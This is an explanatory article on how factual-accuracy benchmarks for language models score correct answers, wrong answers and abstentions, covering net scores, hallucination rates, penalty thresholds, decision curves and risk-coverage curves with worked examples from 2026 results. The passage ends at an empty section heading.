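Few factual tests in use today state a penalty for wrong answers, and each handles abstentions differently. SimpleQA counts abstentions separately, but whoever reports the results decides which figure to put first. According to Kalai and colleagues, that figure is often accuracy, which is not what SimpleQA's creators intended. Google put accuracy first for SimpleQA Verified in its Gemini 3 Pro model card.

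Results on both tests also include the F-score, which gives an abstention slightly more credit than an error. With no scoring rule, GPT-5-mini and o4-mini had similar F-scores, about 23% and 21%, but the same replies gave them very different net scores, −5 and −56.

FACTS Parametric, the closed-book part of Google's FACTS suite, reports a hedging rate, which is the share of questions on which the model gives no definite answer, and an attempted accuracy, which is the share of the remaining questions it answers correctly. GPT-5 hedged on 13.3% of the questions and was right on 64.3% of its attempts. OpenAI's older o3 hedged on 1.9% and was right on 58.2% of its attempts.

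Multiplying the share of questions attempted by the share of those answered correctly gives accuracy over all questions. GPT-5 attempted 86.7% of the questions and got 64.3% of those right, so it was right on about 56% of all questions and wrong on about 31%. The same calculation for o3 gives 57% right and 41% wrong. Accuracy alone would put o3 ahead by a point or so, even though it gave about ten more wrong answers per hundred questions.

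Attempted accuracy is 100% minus the error rate among the questions a model answers, so readers also need the hedging rate, which is the share of questions it doesn't answer. With both figures, they can calculate the shares of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, but a model card that gives only a combined score for the FACTS suite omits both.

HalluHard checks the claims a model makes over a long conversation, which is closer to how people use chatbots. A single reply may contain eight true claims and two false ones, so it can't be given one of the three grades used for short answers. Suppose one model makes ten claims and gets two wrong, while another makes four and gets one wrong. The second has a higher error rate per claim (25% against 20%), but it told the user fewer falsehoods and fewer truths. The rate alone doesn't show how much either model said. Reporting the number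 of claims per conversation would show this, as coverage does for short questions.

### AA-Omniscience and its October 2026 revision

AA-Omniscience's headline figure, the net score, penalizes errors. Jackson and colleagues drew the original 6,000 questions from academic and industry sources, on 42 topics in six areas: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Kalai and colleagues point out that under a net score, a guess is worthwhile only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. They consider this better than accuracy, which rewards any guess, but they don't think a 50% threshold suits every use.

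The test discloses only part of its rubric to the model. The instructions state that abstaining is better than being wrong, but not how many points are at stake. A model that gives this warning a lot of weight may abstain too often to maximize its net score.

Partially correct answers count as zero in the net score, and the hallucination rate groups them with abstentions, so a model can avoid an error by being vague. Such answers seem to be rare. On the original questions, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4%, got 67.2% right and had a hallucination rate of 72.6%. The last two figures imply that about 23.8% of its replies were wrong. The remaining 2.4% of questions were attempted but marked neither right nor wrong, so those answers were probably partially correct.

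A net score can hide an increase in wrong answers, as the same announcement shows. Fable 5.1's predecessor, Claude Fable 5, got 65.4% of the questions right and had a hallucination rate of 63.6%, which means it was wrong on about 22.0% of the questions. Fable 5.1's shares of correct and wrong answers were both 1.8 points higher, so its net score was the same. For someone who thinks a wrong answer does more harm than a correct one does good, Fable 5.1 did worse than Fable 5 on this test.

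Artificial Analysis released version 1.1 of the benchmark in October 2026. This version has 3,000 questions, half as many as before, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The firm dropped questions that had become too easy to show differences between models, along with the 600 it had published from the first version. It also corrected ambiguous questions and added new ones. A second language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, grades the replies.

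Most models score lower on version 1.1, which Artificial Analysis attributes to the change of questions. Scores from before October therefore can't be compared directly with later ones. Fable 5.1's net score rose from 43 to 46, but that doesn't mean the model improved.

The firm publishes some of the new questions and keeps the rest private, so that developers can't train their models on all of them. When version 1.1 launched, the 86 models the firm had tested scored almost the same on the public and private questions, with an average difference of 0.2 points. So far there is little sign that models have an advantage on the public ones.

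### A different leader in every column

The leaderboard ranks models separately by net score, accuracy and hallucination rate, and a different model led each ranking both before and after the revision. The September figures come from the leaderboard that Jackson and colleagues launched using the original questions.

| Column | September 16, 2026, original questions | About November 1, 2026, version 1.1 |
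|---|---|---|
| Highest net score | GPT-6 Astra, 44 | Gemini 4 Carbon, 54 |
| Highest accuracy | Claude Fable 5.1, 67% | Claude Fable 5.1, 68% |
| Lowest hallucination rate | MiniCPM5-1B, 1% | Gemini 4 Argon, 4% |

These rankings go out of date quickly. In mid-November, Artificial Analysis announced results for two newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, on its broader index of AI ability, and either model could have changed the order here.

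The error rate given earlier for Gemini 4 Carbon, about 5%, takes two equations to recover, because the model's accuracy isn't among the top three that Artificial Analysis lists in words. Write c for the share correct, w for the share wrong, n for the net score and h for the hallucination rate. Then:

n = c − w, so c = n + w

h = w / (1 − c), so w = h(1 − n − w)

Solving for w gives w = h(1 − n) / (1 + h). With n = 0.54 and h = 0.11, w is 0.11 × 0.46 / 1.11, or about 0.046. Adding the net score gives an accuracy of about 59%. Rounding in the published figures moves the error rate by only about a quarter of a point.

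Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but its net score wasn't in the top three, so that score was at most 46. By the same equations, its accuracy was at most about 49%, and it was wrong on no more than about 4% of the questions. Argon was more cautious than Gemini 4 Carbon, and per hundred questions it gave at most a few fewer wrong answers and at least nine fewer correct ones. That trade could be good in a hospital and bad in a quiz, but the hallucination column shows only the reduction in wrong answers.

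A reader who combines columns also has to check that the rows match, because the leaderboard lists some models several times, once for each level of reasoning effort. Claude Opus 5.5 came second on net score at its "max" setting, with 48, and third on accuracy at "xhigh", with 66%. Subtracting that net score from that accuracy would give an error rate of 18%, but this figure would mix results from two settings.

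### Low hallucination rates from small models

MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate on the leaderboard in September because it answered almost nothing. More complete figures are available for the larger MiniCPM5-2B. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that this model attempted 29% of the questions, got 8% right and had a net score of −12. It was therefore wrong on about 20% of all questions, or more than two-thirds of those it attempted. Its hallucination rate was still only 22% because it declined most of the questions it couldn't answer.

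On the same questions, Fable 5.1 had a hallucination rate of 73%, more than three times MiniCPM5-2B's. The two models gave wrong answers almost equally often, Fable 5.1 on 24% of the questions and MiniCPM5-2B on 20%, but Fable 5.1 got 67% right and MiniCPM5-2B got 8%. The hallucination column would badly mislead a buyer looking for a reliable source of facts.

### What the scores add to a general ranking

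Kalai and colleagues wanted the main leaderboards to penalize errors, and to a small extent this has happened. Artificial Analysis combines nine tests into an overall ranking called the Intelligence Index. The November 2026 version gives 10% of the total weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and another 5% to the non-hallucination rate (100% minus the hallucination rate), which rewards a model for avoiding errors when it doesn't know the answer.

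Under this combination, a model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero and score 5 points. A model that answered every question and got half of them right would also score 5 points, all for accuracy. The two would also tie on the net score, at zero.

A model can learn something new, make no additional mistakes, and raise its net score without raising its score in the index. Out of every 100 questions on version 1.1, Fable 5.1 got 68 right and 22 wrong, and declined or only partly answered 10. Its non-hallucination rate was therefore 10 out of the 32 it did not get right, or 31%. If it learned the answer to one of the questions it had declined, its net score would rise by one point. In the index, it would gain 0.10 points for accuracy but lose 0.11 points because its non-hallucination rate would fall to 9 out of 31, or 29%, so its place in the overall ranking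 would not improve.

This happens because the denominator shrinks, which is also why Mythos 5 had a high hallucination rate. If Artificial Analysis instead used the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly, replacing an abstention with a correct answer would always raise the total.

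## Choosing between models when a wrong answer has a stated cost

Accuracy treats a wrong answer as free, and the net score makes it cost exactly what a correct answer earns. A buyer whose errors cost more or less than that can set a different price and rescore the same models from their accuracy and error rates:

1. Count a correct answer as one point.
2. Estimate how many points a wrong answer loses. This is the penalty, k.
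3. For each model, multiply the error rate by k and subtract the result from the accuracy.
4. Compare the best score with zero, the score for never using a model's answers.

If a correct answer saves a clerk ten minutes and a wrong one takes half an hour to fix, k is 3. On AA-Omniscience, Claude Mythos 5 got 73.4% of the questions right and 20.9% wrong, so it scores 73.4 − 3 × 20.9 = 10.7. Claude Opus 4.8 got about 58% right and 21% wrong, so it scores about −5. For questions like these, the clerk should use Mythos 5, and would do better with no model than with Opus 4.8.

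Mythos 5 saves only 107 minutes over 100 questions. If the clerk spends a minute typing each question and reading the reply, the gain falls to 7 minutes. Zero is the right baseline only if asking takes no time and an abstention leaves the user no worse off.

### From a penalty to a confidence threshold

The penalty also determines how sure a model should be before it answers. If its answer has probability p of being right, the average scores are:

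Answer: p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−k) = p − k(1 − p)

Abstain: 0

Answering is worthwhile when p, the probability of being correct, is greater than k / (1 + k), where k is the penalty for a wrong answer. That value is the confidence threshold, t, so k = t / (1 − t). Thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90% correspond to penalties of 1, 3 and 9. The penalty rises steeply as the threshold approaches 100%, reaching 99 at a threshold of 99%.

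The same algebra works for a whole test. If c is the accuracy and w the error rate, these three conditions are equivalent:

c − kw > 0

c / w > t / (1 − t)

c / (c + w) > t

The left side of the last line is the share of the model's answers that are right, so a model scores above zero only if that share exceeds t. For Mythos 5 the share is 78%, so the model is worth using at a threshold of 75% but not at 90%, where it scores −115.

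A model can score above zero even if some of its answers lowered its score. Mythos 5 could be nearly certain to be right on most of the questions it answers and have a one-in-three chance on the rest. At a threshold of 75%, it would then score higher by declining the rest.

C. K. Chow derived the rule in 1957 for machines that read printed characters and could reject a character instead of guessing. The machine rejects a character when the probability of its most likely reading falls below a cut-off, which depends on how much an error costs compared with a rejection. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) showed that the error rate can be calculated from how often the machine rejects at each cut-off. No other rule rejects fewer characters for a given error rate, provided the machine's probabilities are correct. A language model has to estimate its own chance of being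 right, and the estimate can be far off.

Negative marking in exams uses the same arithmetic, sometimes just to cancel out the expected gain from blind guessing. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, give the example of a four-choice test with 3 points for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. A blind guess scores 1/4 × 3 − 3/4 × 1 = 0 points on average. In the units used here, k is 1/3 and t is 25%. A candidate who can rule out one option still gains by guessing, so this penalty is far too low for uses where errors do serious harm.

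### Break-even penalties

A buyer often doesn't know k precisely, and may not need to. Two models score the same when

k = (c₁ − c₂) / (w₁ − w₂)

and the buyer only has to decide which side of that value the real cost lies on.

OpenAI compared two small models on SimpleQA. If a wrong answer loses k times what a correct answer gains, o4-mini scores 24 − 75k and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores 22 − 26k. The scores are equal when k is 2/49, or about 0.04. Above that, gpt-5-thinking-mini is the better of the two, but its score falls below zero once k passes about 0.85. A buyer who loses as much from an error as they gain from a correct answer should therefore use neither model for questions this hard.

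Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.6 are harder to choose between. By Anthropic's figures, Sonnet 5 scores 46.9 − 26.5k and Opus 4.6 scores about 51.3 − 30.3k. Opus 4.6 scores higher until k reaches about 1.2, and Sonnet 5 does after that. Because Anthropic rounds the net score, the crossing could be anywhere from about 1.0 to 1.3.

Sonnet 5 is the right choice of the two only in a narrow range of k, because its score reaches zero when k is about 1.8. Beyond that, the buyer should use neither, even where Sonnet 5 scores higher, as it does at k = 9 (−192, against −221 for Opus 4.6).

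Among newer models, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, but it loses its lead at quite a low penalty for wrong answers. Its share of correct answers is about nine percentage points higher than Gemini 4 Carbon's, and its share of wrong answers is 17 points higher, so their scores are equal when the penalty, k, is about 0.5. Fable 5.1 is the better choice of the two only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about half the credit for a correct one.

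### Decision curves

Doctors face a similar choice when they decide whether a test result justifies treatment. Vickers and Elkin introduced decision-curve analysis for this purpose in 2006. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* explains that they wanted a method that was more informative than the usual statistics and easier to use than a full analysis of every cost and outcome.

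The method starts from a threshold probability, the lowest risk of disease at which a doctor or patient would choose to intervene. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* gives an example in which missing a cancer is four times as harmful as performing an unnecessary procedure. The threshold is then 1 / (4 + 1), or 20%. The net benefit of using a test at threshold t is:

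Net benefit = TP / n − (FP / n) × t / (1 − t)

TP is the number of patients with the disease whom the test flags (true positives), FP is the number without it whom the test flags (false positives), and n is the total number of patients. If correct answers replace true positives and wrong answers replace false positives, net benefit becomes c − kw. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* traces the idea of subtracting weighted false alarms to Peirce and notes that the true gains and losses are usually impossible to measure. Analysts therefore plot net benefit over a range of thresholds rather than at one.

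The plot helps when other measures conflict. *Decision curve analysis* describes two models for predicting prostate cancer. One was better at ranking patients by risk, but its predicted risks did not fully match the actual ones. A doctor can tell from net benefit which model leads to better decisions, but not from either of these facts.

Each row below gives the points for one model's plot, per 100 questions. The last column gives the threshold at which the model is no longer worth using.

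| Model and test | t = 0% (k = 0) | 25% (k = 1/3) | 50% (k = 1) | 75% (k = 3) | 90% (k = 9) | Reaches zero at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, SimpleQA | 24 | −1 | −51 | −201 | −651 | 24% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini, SimpleQA | 22 | 13 | −4 | −56 | −212 | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, AA-Omniscience | 51 | 41 | 21 | −40 | −221 | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, AA-Omniscience | 47 | 38 | 20 | −33 | −192 | 64% |
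| Claude Mythos 5, AA-Omniscience | 73 | 66 | 53 | 11 | −115 | 78% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 68 | 61 | 46 | 2 | −130 | 76% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 59 | 57 | 54 | 45 | 17 | 93% |
| Never using an answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

Each model's score plotted against k is a straight line that starts at the model's accuracy and falls by its error rate for every extra point of penalty. The lines become curves when plotted against t, as in medicine, and fall slowly at first and then steeply. The curves for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 5 stay close together, cross at about 54%, and drop below zero roughly ten percentage points above that. Gemini 4 Carbon starts well below Fable 5.1 but stays nearly level, and it is the only model worth using at a threshold of 90%. Fable 5.1's score of 2 at 75% is so close to zero that rounding in the published figures could change its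 sign.

Medical decision curves also show a "treat everyone" line. The equivalent for a language model is to act on its best guess for every question. In the Nature experiment described earlier, the extra answers that GPT-5-mini gave when told to guess were worthwhile only if k was below about 0.1, or a threshold of about 9%.

### What the lines leave out

A medical model gives each patient a risk, so an analyst can raise the threshold to count fewer patients as positive. An analyst can't do this with a single pair of accuracy and error rates. The straight lines are correct only if a model gives the same answers whatever the penalty, but a model told that an error loses nine points might abstain more.

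The Nature experiment shows how much this can matter. For each of the four models, the table lists a score projected from its answers without a scoring rule, then its actual score on SimpleQA when told the rule. Moon (2026) quotes the actual scores in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*. Rounding could throw off the projections for k = 9 by about ten points.

| Model | k = 3, projected | k = 3, told the rule | k = 9, projected | k = 9, told the rule |
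|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | −13 | −5 | −181 | −150 |
| GPT-5 | −83 | −31 | −347 | −134 |
| Grok 4 | −92 | −17 | −374 | −119 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −53 | −20 | −233 | −101 |

All four models scored higher than projected, but still below zero. Gemini 3 Pro, projected to rank first at k = 9, came last. A buyer facing a high penalty for wrong answers should therefore use the projected lines to shortlist models, then test the shortlist with the penalty stated in the prompt.

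### Do models follow a stated threshold?

A model that abstains more when its prompt includes a scoring rule may be applying the threshold or may only be reacting to the mention of abstaining. Moon, an independent researcher, designed a test to distinguish the two. It covers four small open models (OLMo 3 7B, OLMo 2 7B, Tulu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B) at three stages of training each, for 12 versions in total. The main set has 1,000 short factual questions, half from TriviaQA and half from PopQA. Moon used 500 of them to compare prompt formats.

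The basic prompt uses the Nature experiment's wording, which gives partial credit for abstaining. At t = 75%, for example, it instructs the model to abstain if its probability of being correct is below 75% and specifies that an abstention counts as 75% correct. A second format adds one line instructing the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain".

The table gives abstention rates at thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%.

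| Model | Rule alone | Rule plus the "I abstain" line |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, final version | 80%, 70%, 68% | 97%, 97%, 98% |
| Tulu 3, final version | 8%, 4%, 3% | 82%, 76%, 78% |
| OLMo 2, final version | 5%, 6%, 5% | 95%, 94%, 94% |
| SmolLM3, final version | 12%, 10%, 8% | 92%, 93%, 94% |
| Average of all 12 | 24%, 20%, 19% | 93%, 91%, 92% |

At a 75% threshold, the extra line raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% barely changed abstention, and with the rule alone, the models abstained 5.5 points less at 90% than at 50%. Other changes in wording also had large effects. Two paraphrases of the rule at 75% produced abstention rates of 35% and 10%. Permission to say "I don't know", with no threshold, produced a rate of 55%.

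A model could follow the instructions in the second format and still abstain at a near-constant rate if it gave almost all of its answers less than a 50% chance of being right, because it would then decline them at every threshold. OLMo 3's final version declined 483 of the 500 questions at the 50% threshold, and only 32% of its answers were right when it wasn't allowed to decline. But four other models, which abstained on between 38% and 66% of questions, could have abstained much more often, and raising the threshold increased their abstention rates by at most 3.4 percentage points.

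Moon's stronger evidence comes from individual questions. A model that follows the rule, and whose confidence doesn't depend on the threshold, can't decline a question at 50% and then answer it at 90%. With the rule alone, the models showed this inconsistency on 13.5% of questions on average, and one version did so on 40%. Moon notes that random variation could cause some of these reversals, and that the stated threshold might change a model's confidence.

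In a further test, the models did not have to estimate their confidence. Moon showed each model its own answer, stated the probability that it was correct, gave the rule and asked whether to answer or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the models averaged 0.04. The average rose to 0.18 when the prompt described a quiz without showing a question or answer. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored higher when shown their own answers (0.46 and 0.31), but raising the threshold hardly changed how often they abstained on real questions.

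With the rule alone, all 12 versions scored below zero at 75%, between −108 and −23. Not all open models did, as OLMo 2 32B scored +33. The study tested small models on short questions, so it provides little direct evidence about the systems most buyers would choose.

### How the coding of abstentions changed the result

Moon counted abstentions in two ways. The first used a language model to classify whether each reply gave an answer, as in SimpleQA. The second used a simpler program to search the reply's first sentence for phrases such as "I don't know" or "not sure".

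The program and the language model judge often disagreed about which replies were abstentions, because many replies avoided answering without saying so at the start. At 75% with the rule alone, both methods counted 12.7% of replies as abstentions, and the judge counted another 7.7% that the program did not. For OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3, the program found almost none of the abstentions that the judge found.

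For OLMo 3's final version, using a program instead of a language model to identify abstentions lowered the score at 75% from −27 to −54, even though the verdicts on which answers were correct stayed the same. The two methods disagreed on 207 of 1,000 replies. The program counted 143 of these as answers, while the language model classified them as abstentions. Most of the 143 were wrong, and each wrong answer lost three points.

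The main finding held either way, since all 12 versions still scored below zero under the program's coding. A comparison with the models' stated confidence was less robust. The models answered about 6 points more often when their stated confidence was above the threshold than when it was below under the language model's coding, but about 3 points less often under the program's. The program also graded correctness differently, so the coding of abstentions may not explain all of that change. The language model looks more trustworthy, since it agreed with hand-checked labels on 97% of 240 randomly chosen replies, compared with 84% for the program.

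How a benchmark classifies responses can also change comparisons between frontier models. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether AI agents hold back from actions they shouldn't take. In its main results, it counts an agent as failing if it takes no critical action but doesn't say why. By this scoring, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 79.0% for abstaining and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 65.2%. With full credit for silent abstentions, the scores were 86.1% and 82.6%, so Claude's lead shrank from about 14 points to less than four.

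### Other tests of stated penalties

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, with penalties for wrong answers from 0.1 to 100 in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA Diamond (a graduate-level science test), and a set of school mathematics problems. The models kept answering almost every question, even when the penalty justified answering only at 99% confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini's decisions matched what its stated confidence implied only 26% of the time.

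This looks worse than the Nature result, in which stating a penalty made frontier models more cautious. The type of question may explain part of the difference. GPT-5-mini abstained on most SimpleQA questions even with no penalty, and a model may detect a gap in its knowledge of names or dates more easily than an error in its reasoning on a hard problem.

Earlier models could handle the arithmetic of a bet but didn't apply it to their own answers. Wu and colleagues tested six models from 2024 under a rule where a correct answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so refusing was always best. The models refused only 6% to 42% of GPQA questions. When the question was replaced with a plain gamble among four boxes, the models refused 93% to 99% of the time.

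A low penalty can also make it hard to tell whether a model is ignoring the rule. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (Kim and Jung, 2026) removed the correct option from multiple-choice questions, and its scoring rule gave 4 points for a correct answer and deducted 0.5, 1 or 2 for a wrong one. According to Moon, an instruction to abstain had more effect than the size of the penalty. But those penalties imply confidence thresholds of only 11% to 33%, so a model that believed one of the three remaining options was right could guess without losing points on average.

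Models can have their own abstention threshold even when none is stated. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, found that Qwen 80B tended to abstain when its confidence fell below about 67.5%, as if a wrong answer lost two points. When they gave it a threshold, its decisions still depended more on its own confidence than on the stated number. In preliminary tests for *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026), behavior instead shifted abruptly, from answering nearly every time under looser instructions to abstaining nearly every time under stricter ones. The researchers chose 60% because it produced a mixture of both.

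### Applying the penalty outside the prompt

If a model doesn't apply the threshold itself, a buyer can apply it with software. The model answers every question and states its confidence in each answer, and a program discards answers with confidence below t. Wang and colleagues found that this reduced losses for all ten models on Humanity's Last Exam at high penalties. But all ten still scored below zero because their stated confidence was far too high. For example, Gemini 3 Flash's stated confidence averaged 89%.

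Moon corrected for overconfidence by rescaling the models' ratings against questions with known answers. With a threshold of 50%, this scored 13 points higher than the "I abstain" format. At 75% the gain was under two points and could have been due to chance. The correction also didn't transfer reliably between datasets. When Moon fitted the rescaling on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, the average score at 75% fell to about −26. A buyer who tries this needs questions with known answers that resemble the ones they plan to ask.

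Models can also be trained to follow thresholds, although Moon's attempt was fragile. A version of OLMo 3 trained on thresholds of 50% and 90% answered 31% of questions at the 50% threshold but only 17% at 30%, where it should have answered more. Telling it to keep replies to a few words raised its answer rate at the 75% threshold from about 1% to more than 90%.

According to Moon, *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) found that models trained separately for each penalty beat an outside threshold at high penalties, whereas a single model told the penalty responded only weakly. In one of the paper's examples, penalty training cut wrong answers from 48.4% to 7.8% and raised abstentions from zero to 70.3%. These figures imply that correct answers fell from about 52% to 22%, so the penalty-trained model is the better choice only if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than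 about 0.7 times the value of a correct one.

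## Plotting error against the share of questions answered

A tester can make a model more cautious after a test by discarding answers below a confidence cutoff. Each cutoff leaves a different share of the questions answered and a different error rate among those answers. A risk-coverage curve plots these pairs, whereas a model card that reports one test run gives a single point.

On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini answers 48% of questions and gets 54% of those answers wrong, while o4-mini answers 99% and gets 76% of them wrong. A reader can't tell from these two plotted points which model is better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. If o4-mini's answers came with confidence scores, a tester could keep only the 48 most confident answers per 100 questions. To match gpt-5-thinking-mini, those 48 would have to include 22 of o4-mini's 24 correct answers.

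Selective classification is the study of classifiers that may decline to answer. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) named the risk-coverage tradeoff in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*. Risk is the error rate among the questions answered, and coverage is the share of questions answered. Chow's earlier rule for rejecting characters assumed the probabilities were already known, whereas El-Yaniv and Wiener asked what a classifier can achieve when it has to learn from a limited sample.

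At one end of the curve, the classifier answers everything, and at the other it makes no errors. It can always avoid errors by declining everything, but El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that if it chooses among a finite number of rules, one of which is perfect, it can avoid all errors and still answer a guaranteed share of cases. With infinitely many rules, there are problems where it can avoid all errors only by declining everything. These results assume a perfect rule exists, so they don't apply directly to language models, but a very low error target can also leave a language model answering almost no questions.

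### A cutoff that guarantees a maximum error rate

A buyer may know what error rate is tolerable but not how to put a price on a wrong answer. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) presents a procedure designed for this situation. It needs a trained classifier, a confidence score for each answer, and a sample of cases with known answers.

1. Sort the sample by confidence and try a cutoff in the middle.
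2. Count the answers above the cutoff and the errors among them.
3. Calculate the highest true error rate that is still plausible given those counts.
4. If that upper limit is below the target, try a looser cutoff. Otherwise, try a stricter one.
5. Repeat from step 2, halving the range of cutoffs each time.

The upper limit in step 3 depends heavily on the number of answers. If m answers contain no errors, the limit b solves (1 − b)^m = δ, where δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. With δ at 5% and a single cutoff fixed in advance, a tester needs 299 error-free answers to guarantee an error rate of at most 1%, 59 for at most 5%, and 29 for at most 10%. Trying several cutoffs raises these numbers, because the procedure has to divide δ among them.

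Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the procedure on image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, their network got about 6.5% wrong when it answered everything. With a target error rate of 1%, it answered 78.6% of new images and got 0.92% of those wrong. On ImageNet, a much harder set, they guaranteed a 2% error rate with 99.9% certainty while answering almost 60% of images. An ImageNet answer counted as right if the correct label was among the network's five best guesses.

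The confidence score only has to rank the answers. A model that is right 80% of the time when its confidence score is 99% can still have a good curve if its wrong answers tend to get lower scores than its right ones. The guarantee holds only if new questions come from the same source as the sample. If a lab sets the cutoff using trivia questions, for example, the guarantee does not cover questions from a hospital.

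### Drawing the curve for a language model

1. Ask the model every question and require an answer.
2. Record a confidence score for each answer, and grade the answer right or wrong.
3. Sort the answers from most to least confident.
4. Keep the most confident answer, then the top two, and so on down the list. At each step, divide the number kept by the number of questions to get the coverage, and divide the wrong answers by the number kept to get the error rate among answers.
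5. Plot that error rate against coverage.

Answers with the same score have to enter the curve together, because no cutoff can separate them. If the model still declines some questions, its curve ends below 100% coverage. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) plots the same kind of curve by moving the cutoff from 0 to 1, and also reports the error rate at 80% and 90% coverage.

Suppose two models each answer 100 questions, and a tester sorts each model's answers into five groups of 20, from most to least confident. Model A gets 19, 16, 12, 8 and 5 right, or 60 in all. Model B gets 14, 13, 13, 12 and 12 right, or 64 in all.

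| Coverage | A: wrong so far | A: error rate among answers | B: wrong so far | B: error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 5.0% | 6 | 30.0% |
| 40% | 5 | 12.5% | 13 | 32.5% |
| 60% | 13 | 21.7% | 20 | 33.3% |
| 80% | 25 | 31.3% | 28 | 35.0% |
| 100% | 40 | 40.0% | 36 | 36.0% |

Model B is more accurate than Model A, 64% to 60%. But at 40% coverage, when each model answers only the 40% of questions it is most confident about, A gets 12.5% of its answers wrong and B gets 32.5% wrong. B's confidence scores are nearly useless for deciding which questions it should answer, since its most confident answers are only slightly more accurate than its least confident ones.

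The curves cross in the last group, where A adds 15 errors and B adds 8. If the errors are spread evenly within the group, then after x more questions A has made 25 + 0.75x errors and B has made 28 + 0.4x. These are equal when x is about 8.6, so the curves cross at about 89% coverage, with both models wrong on about 35% of their answers. A is the better choice for a buyer who can send more than about 11 questions in 100 to a person, and B is better for one who needs every question answered.

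Some models abstain without giving a score, so a tester can't draw their curves. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compares the error rate of such a model with that of a model that has a curve, after setting the second model's cutoff so that both have the same coverage. A reader can use the same method to compare a model card's single point with another model's curve, if both come from the same test.

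### Where the confidence score comes from

The last column shows which signals an outside tester can get from a closed model, which outsiders can use only through the developer's website or programming interface.

| Signal | How to get it | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Read the probabilities the model gave to the pieces of text in its answer | Only if the developer provides them |
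| Agreement | Ask the question several times and count how often the answers match | Yes, at several times the cost |
| Stated confidence | Ask the model for a number, for example from 0 to 100 | Yes |
| Prompts for more or less caution | Run the whole test again under each instruction | Yes, one point per run |

#### Token probabilities and agreement

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a probability for each one. Recording these probabilities takes no extra computation, but they measure how likely the wording is as well as the fact. For example, a model may give one date a high probability overall but split that probability between two ways of writing it.

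Counting matches between repeated answers avoids some of that problem if the tester groups answers by meaning. But taking ten samples requires about ten times as many calls and gives at most ten levels of agreement. The consistency check in the Nature experiment used only two samples, so it had only two possible results.

*The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) compares confidence scores by how often a right answer scores higher than a wrong one, where 50% is no better than a coin toss. On TriviaQA, perplexity, which is calculated from average token probability, reached 71%. Counting the different meanings among repeated answers reached 70%. The choice of formula mattered more than the choice between token probabilities and repeated answers, since another token score, based on maximum probability, reached only 48%.

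Asking a model to check its own answers can be a much better way to decide when it should abstain than using token probabilities, but it isn't reliably better. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), the small open model Qwen-7B answered school science questions from the ARC-Challenge test. At a 10% error rate, it could answer 46.3% of them using self-checking, but only 0.9% using average token probability. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the error rate with 80% of questions answered was 39.5% using self-checking and 37.5% using summed token probabilities.

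#### Stated confidence and cautious prompts

Stated confidence is the easiest signal to collect, but models tend to give nearly every answer a high number. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), a test of AI agents that answer questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rated 123 answers between 90 and 100, and about 83% of them were right. If all 123 had the same rating, no cutoff could bring the error rate among them below about 17%. Finer differences, such as between 95 and 99, might still separate some right answers from wrong ones.

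Changing the prompt is slower and gives fewer points. Kalai and colleagues' two runs of GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA gave only two, at 37% and 98.5% coverage. The model may also answer the same question differently under each prompt, so the points don't come from one fixed set of answers. More demanding instructions may not even move a model along the curve in the expected direction, as the reversals in Moon's test showed.

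#### What OpenAI provides

Outside testers can't get token probabilities from GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026). They can still ask it a question repeatedly, but they can't change its temperature, the setting that controls how much answers vary between samples.

In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, users reported getting some token probabilities from GPT-5.1 through GPT-5.4, but not from the original GPT-5 series. If a lab draws a curve from token probabilities, outsiders may therefore be unable to check it.

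In October 2026, OpenAI released the Decisions API, in which its GPT-6 Luna model gives a probability for each of a fixed set of options. The API can't answer an open question such as "Who scored?", but a tester could ask it whether a given answer is correct and use the probability as a score. If the answer came from another model, the curve would describe the two models together.

### Curves published in 2026

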